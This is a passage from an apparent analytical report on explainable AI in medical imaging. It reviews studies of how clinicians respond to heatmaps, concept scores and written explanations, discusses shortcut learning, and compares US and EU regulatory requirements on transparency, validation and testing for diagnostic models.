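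Agreement with wrong predictions may have risen by as much as 11 percentage points or fallen by about 1, so the study does not show that the explanations made clinicians less careful. It also provides no evidence that they helped clinicians catch errors, even though conditions for catching them were unusually good. The diagnosis followed from a short list of visible signs, so a dermatologist who could not find a listed sign in the image had a clear reason to doubt the result.

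Clinicians trusted the system slightly more when it named the same signs they had chosen themselves (correlation 0.09). Their trust was almost the same whether the system reported high or low certainty (6.95 and 6.96 on the trust scale). A clinician who looks mainly for familiar reasons may overlook a warning that the prediction is doubtful.

A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. As the formula above shows, an average gain this small can come entirely from accepting more correct predictions.

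Clinicians also differ in how they react to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations that compared the image with typical examples made the sonographers more confident but had no significant effect on their trust in the model or reliance on it, and some of them did worse with the explanations.

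### Explanations in fluent prose

A language model can turn any prediction into a paragraph of clinical reasoning. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues compared such paragraphs with heatmaps, similar images and a prediction with no explanation. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin images showed a mole or a melanoma, once alone and once with help from a model that classified ten of them correctly.

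| What they saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations gave the largest overall gain only because the model was right so often. If people responded the same way to a weaker model, written explanations would do worse than a prediction with no explanation once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%.

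GPT-4V, a general language model that accepts images, wrote the explanations for predictions made by a separate network. GPT-4V rarely invented a sign, but it often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. For instance, when the network mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. Such an explanation can describe a lesion correctly without showing what the network responded to.

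In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without the model, they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in accuracy. This weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians resisted wrong predictions, which they base on how little those predictions changed accuracy.

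The team's other measure has a related problem. It counts participants as deferential if they were right only on images that the model also got right. That would include someone who ignored the model but did not recognise the diseases in the other images. Medical students fell into this group more often than physicians, which could reflect deference, less knowledge or both.

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reported that clinicians did best with a plain prediction. In the preprint, the gain was about 26 percentage points with the plain prediction and 18 with written explanations, but the difference could be due to chance. The timing of the explanation may also matter. When physicians saw the model's written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than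 when they committed to a diagnosis first. Final accuracy was about the same either way.

The form of the text also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) reports that radiologists did best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a format they know well.

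### The brain-scan trial

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a blog post from October 2026, reported a more favourable result from a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had first presented the trial in a preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced participants looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without a model, once with its prediction, and once with its prediction and annotations on the scan. The model was right in 80% of cases.

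The odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as without a model. A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right 88% of the time. This comparison combines the effects of the advice and the annotations, so the blog post's title overstates the explanation's effect. But Gaube and colleagues report that annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, especially on difficult scans with a bleed.

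They conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This depends partly on how often the model is right. With 40 correct and 10 wrong predictions, a reader who rejects one in ten of the correct ones makes four errors. The same reader would have to accept four of the ten wrong ones to make as many errors by overtrusting the model. In a hospital where a shortcut had made the model less reliable, accepting wrong advice could do more harm.

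An annotation is also easier to check in this task than in most others. A bleed has a location and a typical appearance, so a radiologist can look at the marked spot and decide whether it shows one. The trial shows that pointing to a visible finding can help people accept correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment on annotated X-rays, used only correct advice, so it could not test whether anyone would catch a mistake.

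### A shortcut that the explanation cannot name

None of these studies tested a shortcut that was missing from the concept set. In such a test, clinicians would see correct concepts alongside a wrong diagnosis caused by something else, such as a camera's colour cast. The safety studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues used wrong predictions, but the review describes none caused by a feature the explanation had no term for.

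The heatmaps for Jabbour and colleagues' biased models could not show that a model was relying on the patient's age, but they could highlight areas outside the lungs, which gave an attentive clinician a reason for suspicion. A list of correct lung findings would give no such clue. If most clinicians missed the bias even with that clue, there is little reason to expect them to notice it without one.

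Clinicians may still catch some of these errors by looking at the image themselves. HospiMedica reports that in the skin study by Xu and colleagues, people did better than the model on images with atypical features or unrelated artefacts. Looking works for artefacts anyone can see, such as a ruler or a hair, but it cannot work for the scanning trace in the Graz slides, which the researchers themselves could not see.

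Researchers could test directly whether explanations help by training a concept-based model on images in which an artificial colour cast predicts the diagnosis, then showing clinicians cases where the cast leads it to a wrong diagnosis. One group would see only the model's diagnosis, and another would also see the concepts. The researchers would then compare the share of wrong diagnoses each group accepts. Repeating the test with surgical ink instead of the colour cast would show how much the result depends on whether clinicians can see the shortcut.

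### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors should not rely on explanations of individual predictions. A heatmap leaves the viewer to supply the reason for a prediction. If it marks the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious sign there, they will tend to assume the model used that sign. The explanation may also be wrong, and the doctor cannot check it for an individual patient.

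Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend thorough validation on patients from the developer's own hospital and from elsewhere. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi and colleagues do think explanations can help developers find faults in a model, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used counterfactual images.

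Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is important but reply that clinicians need to understand a system before they can justifiably trust it and use it to diagnose better. Their own trial only partly supports this. Clinicians' trust rose, but their accuracy did not clearly improve, and the results do not show that they placed the extra trust in correct predictions.

Validation misses any shortcut that the test data share with the training data. Testing at a new hospital revealed the shortcut in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network because the link between hospital and disease did not hold there. Reliance on chest drains, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, is harder to catch. Drains are a common treatment everywhere, so a test set from another hospital could contain just as many treated patients. The network would then pass again despite doing badly on untreated patients.

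An explanation at the bedside would not necessarily help when the network misses a pneumothorax because the patient has no drain. A heatmap would have no drain to mark, and a list of concepts would correctly show that no drain is present. Testing the network separately on patients without drains reveals the fault, but only if someone has recorded which patients had drains. Validation is therefore limited in much the same way as a concept set, because it can compare only groups that someone thought to define.

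Doctors also need validation results that they can apply to the patient in front of them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) draws on an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing a model's performance. Participants made better decisions when they were shown how the model had performed on similar past cases, especially when the model was confident but wrong, whereas stating its overall accuracy did not help. They did not report understanding the model any better, which suggests that they could learn when to rely on it without an explanation of its reasoning.

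This approach does not require anyone to name the shortcut. If a model often fails on images from one scanner, and the program counts those images as similar, the doctor sees the model's poor record. But the past cases must include such failures. If nearly all the earlier patients with a pneumothorax had drains, the record would look good even for an untreated patient.

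## What US and EU rules require of explanations

Regulators decide which checks a maker must carry out before a diagnostic model reaches a clinic, and what the maker must tell clinicians about it. US and EU rules both contain passages on transparency, and a display of clinical concepts looks like a natural way to comply. Four questions help to judge how well a rule deals with an incomplete concept set:

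- Must the maker state the concept set?
- Must the maker measure the unexplained remainder?
- Must the maker test the model where a shortcut would fail, for instance on images from an unfamiliar camera?
- Must the maker tell the clinician about any of this?

### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, software that helps doctors diagnose disease is normally regulated by the FDA as a medical device. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. The guidance is final, but like most FDA guidance it is not binding.

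Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the statute:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
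4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The independent-review criterion comes close to a legal requirement for an explanation. FDA recommends that makers meet it by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed, including any patient groups in which its performance varies or is untested. For each patient, the software should flag gaps such as missing or unexpected input values. FDA also says that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to that patient, that they should be able to understand the information behind the recommendation, and that the inputs should not omit anything material.

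These recommendations would raise the question of whether a melanoma model's explanation is complete. If a camera's colour cast affects the prediction, seven correct checklist scores omit something material. But the independent-review criterion does not govern image models, so a better explanation cannot make a melanoma model exempt. Any software that analyses a medical image fails the criterion on images and is therefore a device. FDA counts pathology and dermatology images as medical images, as well as X-rays and scans, and includes pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one.

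The boundary of device regulation can fall inside a concept bottleneck model, between the part that scores the concepts and the part that turns the scores into a diagnosis. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary with a guideline-based diagnostic recommendation. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a device under full oversight. By the same logic, a program that adds up seven checklist scores entered by a dermatologist could escape device regulation, but not if it also reads the scores from the image.

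This boundary is reasonable because hidden information, such as a colour cast, enters a bottleneck model through the part that reads the image. But it also means the independent-review criterion covers only software whose inputs are already medical information, where an unnamed image feature is least likely to cause problems.

The 2026 guidance also changed the FDA's grounds for excluding software for time-critical decisions. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the 2022 version excluded it under the criterion on recommendations. The FDA now excludes it under the criterion on independent review, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. The agency cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. In the experiments with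 clinicians described earlier, explanations often failed to prevent overreliance even without an emergency.

Covington notes that the FDA leaves open how it will treat exempt software that relies on proprietary algorithms or novel data sources. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the guidance still relies on the same statutory test. Only Congress could extend that test to images.

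### What device review covers

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA has also issued binding requirements, known as special controls, for some types of device.

One set of special controls covers software that assesses lesions suspicious for cancer in radiology images, the category that includes Koios DS. The maker must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs and limitations, and test both the software alone and its effect on the performance of doctors who use it. The labelling must list the compatible imaging hardware and describe situations where the device may fail, such as poor image quality. It must also summarise the test results by relevant confounders, such as imaging equipment.

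Breaking down results by type of equipment can reveal a shortcut that the overall result does not show. In the two-hospital example, a breakdown by X-ray machine would have exposed the model that relied on darker images. It would not reveal reliance on chest drains, because drains are not imaging equipment.

Under these controls, makers must describe a product's outputs, so the documentation has to list the descriptors the product displays. But makers do not have to measure how much of the risk assessment those descriptors explain.

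In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They also recommend that makers communicate limitations such as known biases. Since the logic is needed only when available, a device without any explanation can follow the principles. They also set no standard for how much of the model's logic an explanation must cover.

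In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers the content of marketing applications and the design, development, deployment and maintenance of devices. The draft recommends reporting performance for patient subgroups and includes an example model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limitations.

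The FDA had not finalised the draft guidance when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on the agency's plans on 2 October 2026. Finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began that month, and the agency took comments on those priorities until 30 November. Even the final version will contain recommendations, so a maker could use another method to show that its device is safe and effective.

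### Disclosure in health-record software

A separate US rule requires certain AI tools to come with information for their users, but the government has decided to repeal that requirement. The rule applies to electronic health-record software certified under a programme run by the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes.

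Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the repeal, explains that since January 2025 certified software with a predictive tool has had to give its users 31 "source attributes". These include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer validated it and planned to monitor it. The repeal removes this requirement, along with developers' duty to carry out risk management for such tools.

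ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* first proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, with one revision to "fully remove" the AI model cards. The final rule drops only 14 criteria but still removes the model cards, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. *Department of Health and Human Services*, by the congressional audit office (GAO), confirms that the rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. The disclosure duties apply until then.

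Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for removing the model cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the whole rule is expected to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose AI tools and check their safety, not clinicians at the bedside.

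The repeal changes little for most of the image models described here, because the duties cover tools supplied as part of certified health-record software, and a separately sold skin or X-ray program usually falls outside them. The 31 attributes don't include a list of concepts or a measure of what those concepts leave unexplained. They do include information about validation on outside data, which can help a hospital judge whether the developer checked the model for shortcuts. After 28 December, hospitals can still request such information in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises.

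The nondiscrimination rule fits image models poorly. It requires hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools with input variables or factors that measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. A vendor could truthfully tell a hospital that race is not an input to a chest X-ray model, but the model may still take in information about race from the pixels. The rule's wording does not settle whether pixels count as a factor that measures race.

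### The EU AI Act on transparency and oversight

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that is itself an AI system is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. This covers most diagnostic software, because programs that inform diagnostic decisions generally fall into a risk class that requires such an assessment. Under the Act, the system's maker is the "provider", and the hospital or practice that uses it is the "deployer".

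Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

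Because of that qualification, a provider whose device offers no explanation does not have to add one. If a device does display concepts, the instructions should describe them, so in practice the provider has to state the concept set. It is less clear whether a display can be "sufficiently transparent" if doctors take seven concepts as the reasons for a prediction that depends mostly on something else. A hospital could argue that nobody can interpret such a prediction properly, and the provider could reply that accuracy figures and clear instructions are enough for appropriate use. The Act sets no threshold that would settle this, and the duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

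Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use. The provider must enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system", remain aware of automation bias, "correctly interpret" the output, and disregard or override it. The article mentions available interpretation tools and methods, which could include heatmaps and concept scores.

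An incomplete concept set is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word. If a provider knows that a colour cast changes the diagnosis without changing the concepts, doctors could hardly understand the device's limitations without being told. But neither article requires the provider to measure how much of the diagnosis the concepts leave unexplained, so the provider may not know about such effects.

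Under the articles, oversight also depends partly on information and design. Yet in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did little to help clinicians catch the biased models. Giving doctors an interpretation tool is therefore weak evidence that they can oversee the model effectively. A provider could test oversight directly by measuring how often doctors accept the device's wrong predictions.

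Regulators and outside assessors receive more information than doctors do. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation of the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise, and how the provider validated it. A measure of how much of the model's behaviour an explanation leaves out would fit in this documentation, but the Act does not mention one.

### Bias and robustness in the AI Act

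Article 10 requires providers to examine the data behind their systems for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect the setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires.

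A link between camera and diagnosis is a bias of this kind if it can lead to wrong diagnoses. The Act does not prescribe how to examine the data, but an audit like the one by Drenkow and colleagues would be one way.

Article 15 requires systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or in its environment. A new scanner or stain changes the environment, so providers have good reason to test for it, but the article does not require tests on images from a new hospital, on the same tissue under two scanners, or on patients without a chest drain. Technical standards could add these requirements.

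The 2026 amendment to the Act makes it easier to test for bias using personal data. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, organisations may process personal data, under strict safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This permission does not help where hospitals never collected the data.

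### The new deadline for medical devices

The amendment also postpones all these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The original date was 2 August 2027. The duties for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as AI for hiring and credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027.

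CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The missing standards could define what "sufficiently transparent" and "as resilient as possible" mean for a skin or X-ray model. If regulators want a completeness measure or a set of shortcut tests, the standards are an obvious place to specify them before August 2028.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". Products with AI functions that only assist users will not automatically face the high-risk duties, as long as a failure poses no risk to health or safety. This is unlikely to help makers of diagnostic software, even though such programs only assist doctors, because a missed melanoma is a risk to health. A stand-alone diagnostic program is also a device in its own right, not a component of one.

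Until 2028, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 contains the main EU rules for these products. It requires software to perform reliably and in line with its intended purpose. The maker must evaluate the device with clinical data, manage its risks, state remaining risks in the instructions and keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale.

EU guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts. The maker shows that the output has a valid association with the patient's condition, that the software computes it accurately and reliably, and that it is useful for the intended patients. For a device that reports a probability of melanoma along with concepts such as an atypical pigment network, the maker would need evidence that the probability predicts melanoma and that the software recognises the pigment network. Both can be true even if the probability does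 not depend on the pigment network.

### What patients can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but it rarely applies to diagnosis. It covers only decisions based on high-risk systems "listed in Annex III". The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If these conditions are met, the person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision.

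Annex III includes AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency, assesses eligibility for public healthcare services or sets prices for health insurance. Diagnostic devices in general are high-risk because of the device rules, not Annex III. If a skin-diagnosis program missed a patient's melanoma, the patient would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that fall under Article 22. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a dermatologist examines a lesion and decides independently, the decision is not solely automated and the right probably doesn't apply.

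The boundary is less clear if the doctor normally follows the program. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a clinic that draws strongly on a melanoma score, but the case did not concern medicine.

In a second credit case, involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled in February 2025 that a person can ask for an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but the court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be.

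This comes closer to requiring faithfulness than the AI Act's wording does. A list of checklist concepts would not describe the principles "actually applied" if the score depended largely on a colour cast. The court's suggestion is also similar to showing a counterfactual image. But a clinic cannot explain a shortcut that neither it nor the maker has found. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says were split from the AI amendment and are still under negotiation.

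### A melanoma device that reports seven concepts

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that reads a dermoscopic image and displays a probability of melanoma with scores for the seven checklist concepts. Many of the melanoma images in the training data came from a clinic whose camera gave them a warm tint. The network learned to add 0.84 to the melanoma logit of any image with that tint, which is as large as the smaller shifts that Rahman and colleagues measured for colour changes.

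A hospital then buys a camera with the same tint. The device now gives a harmless mole a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.40. The seven concept scores stay the same, and all are correct. The table shows what the maker would have to do under each set of rules.

| Question | US device review | EU device regulation | EU AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the seven concepts? | Yes, as outputs of the device | Yes, in describing the device and its use | Yes, as information needed to interpret the output |
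| Measure the unexplained remainder? | No | No | No |
| Test with a different camera? | Partly. FDA can require results by equipment | Partly, through general duties on risk and clinical evidence | Partly, through duties on bias and robustness |
| Tell the dermatologist? | Known limitations and test results | Remaining risks and performance | Known limitations and circumstances that affect accuracy |

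The US entry on cameras depends on the type of device because the special controls that require results broken down by imaging equipment apply to radiology. They would not cover this program directly, though the FDA could set similar conditions for it. The exemption for decision support does not apply because the program analyses images. The health-record disclosure rule would apply only if a health-record vendor supplied the program as part of its certified software.

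How the maker reports its tests determines whether the dermatologist learns of the tint. Suppose the maker tests the device on 1,000 harmless moles. It correctly classifies 85% of the 900 photographed with ordinary cameras, but only 60% of the 100 with the tint. Overall, it is right for 765 + 60 = 825 moles, or 82.5%. The dermatologist can't see the problem from this figure alone, but can if the maker lists results by camera.

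There must also be enough images from each camera. With 100 tinted images, the 95% margin of error around 60% is about 10 percentage points, so the result is clearly below 85%. With only 10 tinted images, the margin is about 30 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

A measure of the unexplained remainder might reveal the tint without anyone having recorded the camera. Suppose the logit depends only on the seven concepts and the tint, and that the two are unrelated in the test images. Let *V* be the variance in the logit that comes from the concepts, *d* the shift that the tint causes, and *q* the share of test images with the tint. The share of variance that the concepts explain is:

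R² = *V* / (*V* + *d*² *q*(1 − *q*))

With *V* = 0.70 and *d* = 0.84, the concepts explain 80% of the variance if half the images have the tint and 92% if a tenth do. If all the images come from one camera, the concepts explain 100%, whether or not that camera has the tint. A company could therefore report a perfect score by testing its device at a single clinic.

### Should regulators require a completeness measure?

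A doctor who sees seven correct concepts on the screen may assume that they account for the diagnosis. When a manufacturer displays such concepts, a regulator can fairly ask how much of the score they explain, just as it asks for evidence that the score is accurate. If they explained as little of a commercial product's score as the 18% in the colorectal cancer model of Wulczyn and colleagues, reviewers could conclude that the displayed concepts are a poor guide to what drives the score.

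The measure can also expose problems that performance tests miss, such as a model's reliance on chest drains when they are common at every test hospital. Regressing the model's score on lung findings could still show that something else affects the score, which would give the maker a reason to investigate. The extra work is moderate if experts have already labelled the test images to check the concept scores, because the maker can reuse those labels.

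But as the tint example shows, the result depends on the test images. A regulator would have to specify which hospitals, equipment and patients the images come from, or results for different products would not be comparable. It would also have to require concept labels from experts. If the maker could use the device's own scores instead, a concept bottleneck that bases its diagnosis on hidden information in those scores would count as fully explained.

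Measuring the remainder, however carefully, does not measure harm, as the tumour-adipose feature and the scanning trace showed. A limit on the remainder could lead makers to remove useful signs of disease that have no name, or to adopt strict bottlenecks, which can reduce accuracy.

If a requirement covered only products with concept-based explanations, a company could avoid it by removing the concepts from the screen, which would leave the model unchanged and the doctor with less information. Regulators could prevent this by setting a standard list of findings for each specialty and measuring every product against it, but experts would then have to label images even for products that display no concepts.

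Performance testing avoids most of these problems because it measures errors that affect patients. It works for any product, with or without an explanation, and existing rules provide a basis for it. The difficulty is choosing the right comparisons. Cameras, hospitals and patient groups are obvious ones, but a maker can easily overlook others, such as patients with and without chest drains.

Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring tests that change the image but not the patient. A maker could photograph the same 100 lesions with several cameras, or scan the same pathology slides on several machines, and report how often the diagnosis changes. Winkler and colleagues used this design to test the effect of surgical ink. Such a test needs no concept labels, and for the melanoma device it would reveal the tint's effect even if both cameras produced the same number of errors.

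The case for making these tests mandatory is stronger than the case for requiring a completeness measure, because a diagnosis that changes with the camera is a fault regardless of the explanation. A completeness measure is better suited to the technical file, where reviewers can treat a large unexplained remainder as a reason to ask for more tests. There is little evidence that a percentage alone would help a dermatologist with an individual patient. A warning that the device gives more false alarms with a particular camera would be far easier to act on.
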